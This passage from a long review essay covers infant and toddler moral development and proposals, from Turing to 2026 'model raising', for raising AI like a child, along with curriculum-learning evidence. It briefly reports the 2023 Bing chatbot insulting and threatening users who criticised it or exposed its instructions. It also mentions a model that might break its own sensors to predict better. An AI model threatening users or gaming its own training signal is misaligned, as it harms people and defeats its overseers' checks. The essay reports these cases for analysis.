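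This strong result shows that film alone doesn't prevent the effect. But it comes from only 24 babies, and Hamlin and collaborators have on average found larger effects than other laboratories. Looking is also harder to interpret than reaching because, as McMillan and colleagues point out, a baby may look longer out of preference, surprise, interest or confusion.

The next two experiments made the rabbits' behavior slightly more like people's. One rabbit behaved the same way every time, while the other behaved the opposite way four times out of five. When the exception came last, babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit in one analysis but not in two others. When it came first, 35 of 69 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, about what would be expected by chance.

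Everyone a baby knows helps at some times and hinders at others. A loving parent hands over one toy and takes away the next because it's sharp. If one exception in five is enough to stop an eleven-month-old from telling a helper from a hinderer, the ability can't be much use for working out who in a household is kind.

*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) raises the possibility that a baby who sees one puppet help another concludes that the two are close, without concluding that the helper is nice. That inference would be useful to a baby, who depends on other people's relationships, but it isn't a moral preference.

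### Toddlers who help

Helping someone takes some effort, unlike preferring a helper. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, then at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig, reported a study in which 24 children aged 18 months watched an adult run into ten different problems. For example, the adult dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and strained to reach it, or walked into a closed cupboard with an armful of magazines. In a control version, the adult threw the peg down on purpose or didn't seem to want the cupboard open.

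Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, usually within ten seconds and before the adult had looked at them or mentioned the problem. Nobody rewarded or thanked them. In six of the ten tasks they acted significantly more often when the adult needed help than in the control version, so they weren't just fetching things for fun. Three young chimpanzees also handed over objects that a familiar human couldn't reach, but didn't reliably help with the other problems. The following year Warneken and Tomasello found that 14-month-olds would also hand over dropped objects.

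This finding has held up much better than the hill experiment. Many laboratories have since seen toddlers hand back dropped objects, and Tara Callaghan and her colleagues found similar helping in Canada, India and Peru. But how often toddlers help can depend on what they were doing just before. In 2014 Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck had a stranger spend a few minutes either rolling a ball back and forth with one- and two-year-olds or playing beside them with a separate ball. The children who had shared a ball with the adult were much more likely to help afterwards, even though helping was supposed to come naturally.

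It's also unclear how much of this helping comes from concern. A toddler might pick up the peg because finishing an action is satisfying, or to join in. Margarita Svetlova and her colleagues compared different kinds of need in 2010 and found that the kind of helping that is the weakest evidence of concern comes first. Children of 18 months readily helped an adult complete an action, but they needed far more prompting to bring a blanket to someone who was shivering. Giving up something of their own was hardest, both for them and for 30-month-olds.

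The evidence for concern is better by age two. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. The pupils narrowed about as much when another adult helped as when the child did, and stayed wide when nobody helped. The children apparently wanted the problem solved, whether or not they got credit for it.

### Paying a child to help

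If toddlers help because they want to, rewarding them might make them help less. In 2008 Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-olds a small toy each time they helped, praised others and did nothing for the rest. Once the toys and praise stopped, the children who had received toys helped about half the time, compared with more than 80 percent in the other two groups.

Psychologists call this overjustification, in which someone who is rewarded for an activity comes to treat the reward as the reason for doing it. The effect is hard to explain if the children had only ever helped for personal gain. But a child who has learned to expect a toy may also just be disappointed when none arrives and lose interest in the game.

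Each group contained only about a dozen children, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The best support comes from a 2016 experiment in which Julia Ulber, Katharina Hamann and Tomasello found that three-year-olds who had received rewards for sharing later shared less than those who had received praise or nothing. But that experiment studied a different behaviour at a different age, and the research teams overlapped. The original result is worth testing independently with hundreds of toddlers, especially as so many parents use sticker charts.

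### Expecting fair shares

Babies are too young to divide sweets themselves, so researchers study how they react when other people share things out. In 2011 Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville showed 15-month-olds an adult sharing out food between two others. The babies looked longer when one person got more, which suggests they had expected equal shares. Other laboratories have reported similar results, and Margoni and Surian found that 69 percent of children chose a fair distributor over an unfair one.

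The evidence on fairness is more consistent than the evidence on helpers and hinderers, but most of the samples are small, and ManyBabies' first four projects didn't test fairness. Expecting equal shares is also very different from wanting them. In the seven-society study, children began refusing to get more than their partner only years later, and in most of the societies they never did.

Talee Ziv and Sommerville tested 150 babies between 6 and 15 months and found that the expectation developed between 6 and 12 months. Around that time it was more common in babies who had begun to share, and among older babies it was stronger in those with siblings. Some of it may therefore come from practice, including early experience of sharing with siblings.

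### Parents' encouragement

Toddlers get practice in helping too. Audun Dahl watched American families at home and found that children were already joining in with chores early in their second year, and that their parents often invited the help or thanked or praised them for it. Much of this help is useless, and Stuart Hammond and Celia Brownell titled their paper on everyday helping "Happily Unhelpful" (in *Early Moral Cognition and Behavior*, 2019). A parent who lets a one-year-old put socks in the wrong drawer and thanks them for it is doing something close to scaffolding.

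Dahl and his colleagues randomly assigned 69 babies aged 13 to 18 months to do simple helping tasks with or without encouragement and praise. Among those under 15 months, encouragement doubled the rate of helping, and they went on helping more for several trials after it stopped. It made no difference to the older babies. This fits a 2013 experiment in which Warneken and Tomasello found that two-year-olds helped just as much whether or not a parent was there to urge them on. Children who help without encouragement at two may still have needed it a year earlier.

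This weakens the argument from early appearance. Toddlers' helping is the most dependable finding about early morality, but by the time it is easy to observe, many children have been invited to help, and thanked for it, for months. The claim about six-month-olds would have avoided that problem, but it has lost the most support.

Still, encouragement builds on an interest that babies already have. In Dahl's experiment, the youngest babies who received no encouragement still helped, about half as often as those who did. One-year-olds don't have to be taught to be interested in what adults are doing or to want to take part. That interest isn't yet concern for other people, and toddlers show it just as clearly when they join in by emptying a cupboard that someone has just filled.

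## Proposals to raise machines like children, and the objections, 1950 to 2026

Encouragement builds on a one-year-old's interest in other people, and a machine might have nothing like that interest. The British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed educating a machine like a child, didn't expect this to be a serious obstacle, because he thought a child's brain started out nearly empty.

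### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it, in order to make a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that sixty people might write the full program by hand in fifty years if they wasted nothing, and he wanted a faster way. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

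Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, except that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can fix it without waiting for a lucky mutation. So even in his plan, the result depends on more than upbringing, because the experimenter also keeps choosing designs that respond well to teaching.

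The teacher would use rewards and punishments, which make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. But Turing saw that these carry very little information. A teacher who can only answer yes or no, and does so *n* times, can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possible lessons. If a text has *L* letters, and each could equally well be any of 26, the pupil needs at least

$$n \ge L \log_2 26 \approx 4.7L$$

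answers to discover it. A poem of 1,000 letters would take about 4,700, though a pupil who knew English could guess many of the letters. Turing imagined a child learning a poem this way, with a blow for every "no", and remarked that the child would end up very sore. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, through which the teacher could give information and orders in a language. Developers of language models now rely on text in much the same way, and use rewards mostly at the end.

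Turing also considered building in a system of logic. If the machine accepts everything its teacher says as true, and the teacher tells it to do its homework, it infers that it should do the homework and starts. That would produce an obedient machine, but nothing in the design would make it care about the teacher or anyone else. Turing was trying to produce intelligence and didn't propose a moral education. But he did foresee that the teacher would often know very little about what is going on inside the pupil, a difficulty that matters a great deal for moral education.

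### Moral stages for artificial minds

In 2008, Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed a moral education for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They presented "Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems" at a workshop after AGI-08, the first AGI conference. In "Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction", they had also considered how people could treat early AGI systems ethically while teaching them good principles.

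Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, summarise the 2008 theory. It combines Kohlberg's stages of reasoning about justice with Gilligan's ideas about care, and holds that a mind reaches mature ethics only by integrating the two. They add that teachers should fit their lessons to the machine's stage, because a system that hasn't learned to share with its peers won't learn much from a lecture on the nature of justice. Teachers should also follow their own principles where the machine can see them, and explain their reasons when they praise or reproach it. Such explanation is close to what Hoffman called induction. The plan was to try this on virtual-world characters run by OpenCog, an open-source AI system, with human players as the teachers.

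Kohlberg's stages are a doubtful basis for such a plan, because a machine could advance through them by learning better arguments without behaving any better. Hoffman's method also relies on a child who already feels something when another child cries. Goertzel and Pitt recognised part of this problem. They traced human empathy to bodily experiences that a program lacks, such as an infant's physical contact with its parents, and recommended giving machines explicit top-level goals instead of human-like motives. Their own characters had drives for things like energy and company, but the designers hadn't chosen these drives to make the characters friendly.

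The philosopher Peter Railton defends a more general version of the idea. His 2020 paper argues that people who want to build morally aware AI have to draw on human moral development, according to the summary on *How to make a moral agent*, a Stanford course page.

### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in *Detached Lever Fallacy* in July 2008. The title comes from a science-fiction plot in which a captain captures an alien ship that can dematerialise, pries the control lever off its bridge and installs it on his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks a loving upbringing is a similar lever, which works only because of the machinery in the child's brain.

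He argues that kind treatment helps make children kind only because evolution gave them brains that respond to it that way. People credit upbringing and overlook the brain because upbringings differ, whereas every child has such a brain.

Yudkowsky adds that a response to the environment takes more design than a fixed trait. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to detect cold and grow fur in response. By the same logic, becoming kind in response to loving parents takes more design than simply being kind. Programmers who can't build a kind AI therefore can't build one that loving parents would make kind. An AI built only to maximise the number of paperclips would still do so if loving parents raised it.

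The point about hidden machinery is strong. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months, treating her much like a human child. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never learned to speak. Her failure to speak is only limited evidence about kindness, which is very different from speech.

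The argument from fur is weaker when it comes to learning. Programmers can write a network that learns whatever language it reads with a small amount of code, but they never managed to write out all of English by hand. A response to the environment can be simpler to specify than a fixed trait if the environment supplies most of the detail. Yudkowsky answers that children do more than copy. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-formed languages turn it into a creole, a new language with a full grammar. Children don't simply copy kindness either, since too much unconditional kindness can spoil a child.

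His argument also assumes that programmers would have to put such responses in deliberately, which now looks wrong. He asked whether they were really going to write, line by line, the code that would make an AI resent its low status and plot against them. Nobody wrote code like that for the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, yet it insulted and threatened some users who had criticised it or exposed its instructions. Presumably its language model had learned from human text how people react to such treatment. The case shows that a machine can acquire human-like responses to good and bad treatment without inheriting them and without anyone designing them, though it doesn't show that the chatbot felt resentment or had any lasting disposition.

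### How much machinery a child inherits

Yudkowsky thinks children inherit elaborate machinery for responding to their upbringing. In 2022 two alignment researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, argued that most of what children inherit is simple. In a 2023 interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP introduced their shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with learning in a human lifetime.

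CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, uses a friend's smile as an example. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward circuits. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, such as a chance to see the friend again. On this theory, people's values are made up of many such shards.

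Shard theory describes the learning process that the human existence proof left unspecified. Genes can wire a circuit to respond to sugar or pain, and perhaps to a smile, but they cannot specify in advance where a brain will store a learned concept such as fairness. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience and found that it resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, a person who adopts a principle may change many habits at once without a separate reward for each.

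Shard theory doesn't imply that a machine would turn out well in a loving family. The learning in the example begins because a smile is rewarding. A learner that found something else rewarding would form other values around the same people, and a language model in pretraining gets no reward from anyone's smile. Small differences in the reward circuits could also matter a lot. Viding's twin study attributed most of the risk of callous antisocial behaviour to genes and none to the shared home. That is awkward for a theory in which experience forms values, unless the genes act on the reward circuits, so that some children hardly enjoy other people's smiles and don't learn much from them.

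Steven Byrnes holds a position between Yudkowsky's and shard theory's. He agrees that most of the brain learns from scratch, but thinks a smaller, inherited part supplies specific social drives, such as the desire to play with other children. Upbringing can shape how those drives develop. Before engineers could raise an AI like a child, they would have to work out how the drives operate and build them in.

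*Nature < Nurture for AIs* (Viteri, 2023) defended the opposite view, that once an AI is capable enough, its training data and training procedure matter more than its underlying design. The main argument is that minds that work well end up alike. For instance, separately trained image classifiers form the same detectors for curves, and values might converge in the same way. Viteri expects that if octopuses had invented modern AI, their values would be reasonably human, because they would first have needed factories, supply chains and large-scale cooperation. But an AI could become able to destroy people long before such pressures made it wise, so Viteri concludes that alignment researchers need to act like good parents.

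The argument is weakest where it moves from cooperation to kindness. Soldiers in an army cooperate very well with each other, but this does not benefit their enemies. Viteri admits that a civilisation of paperclip makers might also coordinate well, and leaves the problem for later.

Byrnes replied that the post never specified the AI. He imagined one that lives in a family's house, as a child would, but wanders around until it finds a chessboard and then plays against itself for ten years, which is nothing like a childhood. Viteri had language models in mind, and proposed a loop in which a model reads an observation, writes a summary of its own state, acts, and adjusts its weights to predict observations better. Another commenter objected that the easiest way for the model to do this might be to break its own sensors.

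By the end both accepted that programmers have to put something in. Viteri thought a light touch, such as designing the loop, would be enough, and considered even a written list of principles heavy-handed. Byrnes thought the essential ingredient was motivation. He asked what would happen if someone built an AI that worked exactly like a sociopath's brain and raised it in a loving family. Viteri agreed that it would grow up to be a sociopath and narrowed the claim to AIs above some unknown level of competence. This is a large concession because, as Byrnes pointed out, some sociopaths are very competent.

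Byrnes also cited twin and adoption studies that found parents have little influence on personality. He acknowledged that these studies cover ordinary families. The Bucharest trial shows that much worse conditions do matter, so a human brain evidently isn't enough by itself either.

### Raising a language model

Aydin and colleagues posted their proposal for "model raising" in June 2025 and published it in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. They don't try to build in social drives. They would rewrite the text that a model learns from, in five ways:

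- First-person perspective: every document reaches the model as something that a single "I" perceives. The text of *Moby Dick* would begin with a remark that "I" am reading it today.
- Lived experience: facts come with a setting and a moral point. The "I" reads a biography of a scientist who falsified data, and reflects on how one lie required more lies and damaged public trust.
- Social interaction: the "I" takes part in conversations as a pupil, friend or relative. In one example a grandfather says that people will be kind to those who are kind to them, and the "I" agrees.
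- Scaffolded order: simple material comes first. The model would read definitions of honesty, then historical cases of corruption, then hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.
- Early commitment: the text reflects the chosen values from the first token, so that the model never learns skills separately from them.

They hope that the "I" becomes the role a model plays by default. Everything the model learns would be connected to that character, so it might be hard to use that knowledge against the character's values. It's plausible that the "I" would become the default role, but less clear that the role would last through later training to play another one. Pretraining also rewards accurate prediction of the grandfather's and the grandchild's lines equally, so the model learns how a kind family talks, which isn't the same as caring about anyone. The grandfather's reason for being kind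 is the kind of exchange Kohlberg placed at stage 2.

A model can't learn honesty in any useful sense from its first tokens, because it can't yet make sense of a sentence. Aydin and colleagues accept that basic language has to come before conversation, and their scripted dialogues are text for the model to predict. Their "scaffolding" is also looser than a tutor's, since it follows a fixed sequence, with no adult adjusting the help to the learner's last attempt.

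They acknowledge several drawbacks. Developers would have to choose the values before training starts. The finished model would be less adaptable, which might put off customers who want a neutral base for their own products. Developers would also need an enormous amount of text rewritten, which is only practical if existing language models do it. That looks feasible, since the K2 Team already used synthetic text on a huge scale.

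Aydin and colleagues suggest that an existing model could act as a teacher and write everything a student model reads. Users can talk today's models out of their values, but no hostile user would be present while the teacher wrote. The student might therefore hold the same values more firmly than its teacher does. But any blind spot in the teacher's judgment could affect the student's whole education. Aydin and colleagues offer this as an idea to consider, without an experiment, and concede that it might be only one of several layers of protection. Experiments such as Synthetic Persona Pretraining test related ideas.

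Nobody can easily check which values a model has absorbed from rewritten stories. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, build on model raising and propose writing selected values as rules that a computer can check. Each rule has a priority, and some rules are strict. For every possible action *a*, the program counts the violated rules at each priority level Π:

$$V_{\Pi}(a) = \sum_{i:\,\pi_i = \Pi} v_i(a)$$

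π*ᵢ* is the priority of rule *i*, and *vᵢ*(*a*) is 1 if action *a* breaks that rule and 0 if it doesn't. The program first rejects actions that break a strict rule, unless every available action breaks one. It then compares the remaining actions from the highest priority down and, at the first level where two differ, prefers the one with fewer violations.

Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, and protecting life has priority 100, while lying would break the rule of truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore ranks lying above telling the truth, although nobody wrote an exception for attackers, and it still records that lying breaks a rule. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports the tie, and a person can settle it or add a rule. Drechsler and Plump suggest turning such cases into new lessons for the model. Yudkowsky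 similarly wrote in 2008 that an AI shouldn't test its limits by misbehaving, as children do, because it could ask instead.

The rules in the demonstration are crude. Endangering one person and endangering a thousand each count as a single violation. If endangering the one person also involves a lie and the two actions are otherwise equal, the program chooses to endanger the thousand. Drechsler and Plump mention measures of risk as a possible refinement. They also stress that the program depends on an accurate description of each action. It can reject manipulation only if something else recognises that a sentence is manipulative. They consider verifying the inside of a language model unrealistic for now. They built the part that compares actions but have not yet raised a model with it. Even a complete version would directly check only whether conduct follows the rules, not whether a model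 trained on the results would come to care about the reasons for them.

### What would count against each side

The proposals and objections rest on different assumptions, and most of these could turn out to be wrong in ways that someone could observe.

| Position | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | A learner can start with very little built in | Teaching keeps failing until designers add many specific motives |
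| Yudkowsky | A learner won't respond to kindness by becoming kind unless its designers build that response in | Kind treatment in training makes a model without such a design lastingly kinder |
| Shard theory | Simple rewards and experience are enough to form human values | People hold complex values that they had no chance to learn |
| Byrnes | Upbringing needs social drives to work on | A model without those drives shows lasting concern for people |
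| Viteri | Above some level of competence, training matters more than design | Very capable AIs with different designs get the same training and treat people very differently |
| Model raising | Values learned along with knowledge are harder to remove | Later training corrupts a raised model as easily as an ordinary one |

The Romanian orphans had human brains but didn't receive the usual care. The chimpanzee Gua received that care but didn't have a human brain. Both missed something that most children get, which suggests that people need both the brain and the care. This evidence can't settle whether a network that has learned human reactions from text has something that could take the brain's place.

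Researchers could get closer by training two models on the same facts and skills, with kind, first-person framing for only one, and then giving both the same further training that rewards misconduct. They would then need to measure what the models do in unfamiliar situations where being kind makes the task harder and nothing suggests that anyone is checking. A questionnaire would mostly test what the models know about kindness.

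Even if the raised model did better, Byrnes could reasonably reply that a model imitating kind people copies behavior that comes from their inherited social drives, and that it might lose this behavior once it starts learning from its own rewards. It would therefore be most informative to test the model after a long period of reinforcement learning on tasks that don't reward kindness. If the model stayed kind, it would be much harder to maintain that an upbringing works only on a mind with inherited social drives.

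## Whether learning needs a long, staged childhood, 1993 to 2026

Aydin and colleagues want a model to begin with simple lessons and reach hard dilemmas later, as a child does. But people may have long childhoods for reasons that don't apply to machines. Young chimpanzees find most of their own food by about age five, while children in foraging societies eat more than they bring in until their late teens. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, the cognitive scientist Elman (1993) found long childhoods puzzling because they endanger the young and burden the adults who protect them. He reasoned that natural selection should have shortened childhood unless its length came with some advantage.

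### Why human childhood is long

In 2000 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues proposed that the advantage of a long childhood is the skill it lets people acquire. Human foragers depend on nutritious food that is hard to get, such as large animals and buried roots, and getting good at finding it takes years. Those years of learning are worthwhile only if people live long enough to use what they have learned, so on this theory large brains, long childhoods and long lives evolved together. Hunting records fit the theory well. In 2020 Jeremy Koster and his colleagues analysed the catches of more than 1,800 hunters in 40 places and found that productivity peaked between 30 and 35, long after the hunters had stopped growing.

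Other skills seem to need much less practice. In 2002 Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe published tests of Hadza foragers in Tanzania. Young people who had spent years at boarding school were as good at digging up roots and shooting arrows at targets as those who had spent their whole lives in the bush. This suggests that learning to get food doesn't take up all of childhood, but it doesn't refute Kaplan, because hitting a target is easier than finding an animal to shoot at.

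The brain's energy use might also explain why children grow slowly. Christopher Kuzawa and his colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain uses about 43 percent of a child's daily energy at its peak, around the age of five. Children's bodies grow slowly at that age and faster as the brain's demand falls. The correlation is striking, but it doesn't prove that the brain's demand slows growth.

A long childhood may have evolved without any advantage of its own. Mammals that live longer as adults also tend to mature later. Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues argue that human lives grew longer because older women who helped feed their grandchildren left more descendants. If so, childhood may have lengthened along with the rest of life.

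The primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy asked how mothers could raise such slow-growing children. In *Mothers and Others* (2009) she cites an estimate that a child needs about 13 million calories to grow up. A mother couldn't supply that alone, especially as she usually had another baby before the last one could feed itself. Fathers, grandmothers and older children had to help. A baby who depended on several people did better if it could tell what they were feeling and win them over. Hrdy thinks this is how humans evolved their unusual interest in one another's minds.

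Comparisons between species give Hrdy some support. In 2014 Judith Burkart and her colleagues tested whether 15 primate species, including humans, would provide food to others in their group without getting any themselves. The species in which mothers had the most help with their young were the most generous. But Hrdy's account explains why babies would be charming at least as well as why they would be kind, since a baby who is good at pleasing adults gets fed whether or not it cares about them. Training a language model on people's ratings raises the same difficulty, because it rewards whatever pleases the raters.

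Gopnik, whose comparison of child-rearing with AI alignment opened the subject, has a different explanation. Her *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* describes childhood as a protected period for exploring, before a person has to plan and provide. She notes that across many species a longer childhood goes with greater intelligence and flexibility in adults. The podcast Mindscape summarizes her view by calling children explorers and adults exploiters, who mostly use what they already know.

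She describes a child's thinking as a "high-temperature" search, a term from computing. A program that searches at temperature *T* picks option *i*, which has value *vᵢ*, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Suppose a program estimates that one option is worth 2 and the only other is worth 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it picks the better one 88 percent of the time, and at a temperature of 5 only 55 percent of the time. The higher temperature wastes many turns, but it's more likely to reveal an error in the estimate for the second option.

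Experiments with children support this. In 2022 Emily Liquin and Gopnik had children and adults decide which blocks to put on a machine that could win or lose them stars. Adults avoided any block that resembled a losing one. Children tried more blocks and lost more stars, but were more likely to work out the real rule. Gopnik's 2026 essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* uses three stories, about a golem, a digital child and stone soup, to describe the abilities that AI still lacks. In the stone soup tale, a traveller claims to make soup from a stone while the villagers supply all the ingredients, much as people supply the text that language models learn from.

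Of these explanations, only Hrdy's is mainly about how people treat each other. Gopnik's applies to values indirectly, because a child who can safely make mistakes can try out ways of treating people and question their parents' beliefs. Slow body growth and the difficulty of hunting would explain a long childhood even if children could learn to be kind in a year. But moral development could still have come to rely on the extra years once evolution had lengthened childhood for some other reason.

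### Starting small

Artificial neural networks don't need food or care from relatives, so they can be used to test whether immaturity itself helps learning. Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" correctly, the network has to keep track of the subject, "boys", and ignore "dogs". It failed when Elman trained it on the full artificial language from the start. It sometimes matched a distant subject and verb correctly but then followed "girl" with "chase".

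Elman then divided the training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase replaced another quarter of them with complex ones. This time the network learned the grammar and could apply it to new sentences. But Elman recognised that children hear complicated speech from the beginning, while their memory grows. So he went back to the full language and erased the network's record of earlier words after every three or four words, lengthening the span in stages. That worked too, although the first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five. The short memory hid the long-range patterns until the network had learned the short-range ones.

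If Elman was right, a child's limitations help the child to learn, and a machine that starts out with an adult's memory is at a disadvantage. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the result and got nearly the opposite. They used almost the same grammar but made some versions more like English by adding rules of meaning, so that dogs could bark but not sing. They trained 240 networks, half of them on simple sentences first. To score each one, they compared its predictions with the correct probabilities:

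$$D = \sum_j t_j \log \frac{t_j}{a_j}$$

Here *tⱼ* is the true probability that word *j* comes next and *aⱼ* is the network's estimate. A perfect network scores zero. On the version without rules of meaning, the score of networks trained on the full language from the start fell from 2.6 before training to 0.024 after it. Starting small never gave better results in the main experiments, and the advantage of starting with the full language grew as the language became more like English.

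Rohde and Plaut then looked for conditions in which starting small would help, and found one: an artificial language in which every sentence was complex and the inner clause was unrelated to the rest of the sentence. In English, the inner clause usually gives some hint of what comes after it. They also tried training settings close to Elman's. Networks that started with the full language still did better, but all the networks did much worse than under Rohde and Plaut's own settings. Elman's first network had probably failed because of its settings, not because it began with too much to learn.

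The longer study, Rohde and Plaut's *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), reported that networks didn't need a limited memory either. They argue that a network learns short patterns before long ones anyway, because the short ones are easier to find. Holding back the hard sentences only lets the network form habits it later has to unlearn.

### Curriculum learning

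Curriculum learning is the practice of ordering a machine-learning model's training examples, usually from easy to hard. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues popularised the term in 2009. In 2021 Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur compared a very large number of orderings for image recognition. Easy-first, hard-first and random orders all worked about equally well under normal conditions, but easy-first helped when training was very short or many labels were wrong.

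For language, the best evidence comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child hears under 100 million words by age 13, a thousandth or less of what a modern model is typically trained on. Entrants in the first round, held in 2023, had either 100 million or 10 million words to train on. More than half of the supplied text was speech, and about 40 percent was meant for children or suitable for them.

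Many of the entrants tried a curriculum, and most got little or nothing from it. *CLIMB* (2023), one of the most thorough attempts, tested three kinds: limiting the vocabulary at first, putting the text in an order inspired by infants, and starting the model on the easier task of predicting what type of word was missing. None consistently beat the same model without a curriculum, but careful choices of architecture and settings helped substantially. The winning entry of the first round used an improved architecture and outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Unlike a child, it also went through the same text hundreds of times.

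Later rounds gave similar results. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), models trained with a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower than others after adjusting for teams' other methods. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 18 if curricula made no difference, so this is weak evidence of harm, with no sign of a benefit. Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) again credits the best results to new architectures and training objectives.

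A fixed order is a crude imitation of what a tutor does, so the 2025 round also let larger models act as teachers. In the organisers' example, a student model continued a text, the teacher rewrote the continuation to be more grammatical and relevant, and the student learned to prefer the teacher's version. This is closer to scaffolding because the teacher responds to what the student has just done, although it doesn't reduce its help as the student improves. Some entries beat this example, but models trained without a teacher generally scored higher. Different teams built the models, so their scores don't prove that teaching was useless. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the latest round, invited more work on feedback from teachers and added a track for languages other than English.

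Researchers may have been ordering the text by the wrong kind of difficulty, since what is easy for a child may not be easy for a network. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) therefore sorts texts by a score taken from the model's own training, instead of by sentence length or reading age. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared the simple speech that adults use with children to Wikipedia in English, French and German, and found that the speech didn't reliably help.

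Ordinary training still includes some staging. Charpentier and colleagues trained one of their comparison models on passages of 128 tokens for the first 60 percent of training, then 256, then 512, which looks a lot like Elman's growing memory. Shorter passages take less compute, so engineers have a reason to start with them even if doing so teaches the model nothing extra. Developers who save their best text for midtraining also order their data, but by quality more than difficulty.

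### Blurred images

A child's early experience might also matter because the child needs it at a particular age. Hubel and Wiesel's kittens lost the use of an eye because they could not see normally through it at the age when they needed to. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They blurred the photographs for the first part of training, as a cataract would blur a child's sight, and then trained the network on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data.

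Networks recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, they made up to three times as many errors as a network trained only on sharp pictures. Achille and colleagues also blurred the pictures for 40 passes at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur came around pass 30, while the network was improving fastest, and blurring later did little or no harm.

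Some early disruptions did no lasting damage. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or scrambled labels recovered fully. Pure noise did less damage than blur, presumably because the network learned nothing from noise, whereas blur trained it for a world without fine detail. The parallel with animals is close, since kittens raised in the dark stay open to change for longer than kittens raised in the light.

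To see what had changed inside the networks, the team measured Fisher information, which is how much a network's answers depend on the exact values of its weights. They added it up over all the weights:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\left[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x) \rVert^2\right]$$

In this formula, *x* is a picture, *y* is a label drawn from the network's own probabilities *p*, and *w* is the weights. The term in brackets is large if a slight change in the weights would greatly change the probability of the label. The total rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as the network kept improving, and the network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. A network trained on blurred pictures relied mostly on its last layer. If the pictures were sharpened early in training, it came to rely mostly on its middle layers instead,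 but it couldn't make that change if they were sharpened later.

Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training would repair the damage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect and then removed most of it by returning the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended. The learning rate in these experiments falls by 3 percent with each pass, so after 140 passes it is about 1 percent of its starting value, and sharp pictures shown then can hardly change the weights. The network did not recover in this way when the rate was low throughout.

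The comparison with brains is therefore weaker than it first seemed. Researchers have partly reopened critical periods in adult rodents, but only with drugs, enzymes and similar treatments, while an engineer can do this in a network by changing one number. Early experience still matters in the network if nobody changes that number.

Two of Pawlak's other results suggest what kind of early experience does harm. Networks first trained on only 2 percent of the pictures, all sharp, ended up worse than those first trained on blurred versions of all the pictures. When Pawlak blurred only some of the ten classes, the network later confused those classes with others, although its overall accuracy stayed high.

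*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) points out that every newborn sees poorly, and that the lack of detail may help the brain learn the overall shapes of objects. Normal infants' sight sharpens within months, so this is compatible with the harm that untreated cataracts do to children.

### Second languages

People who start a second language as adults seldom master it completely, and they rarely forget their first. Young children often do master a second language, and they can forget their first. Some Korean children adopted by French families lost all recognition of Korean, even after living in Korea for up to eight years. Psychologists disagree about whether the brain becomes less changeable on a biological schedule or as a result of learning a first language.

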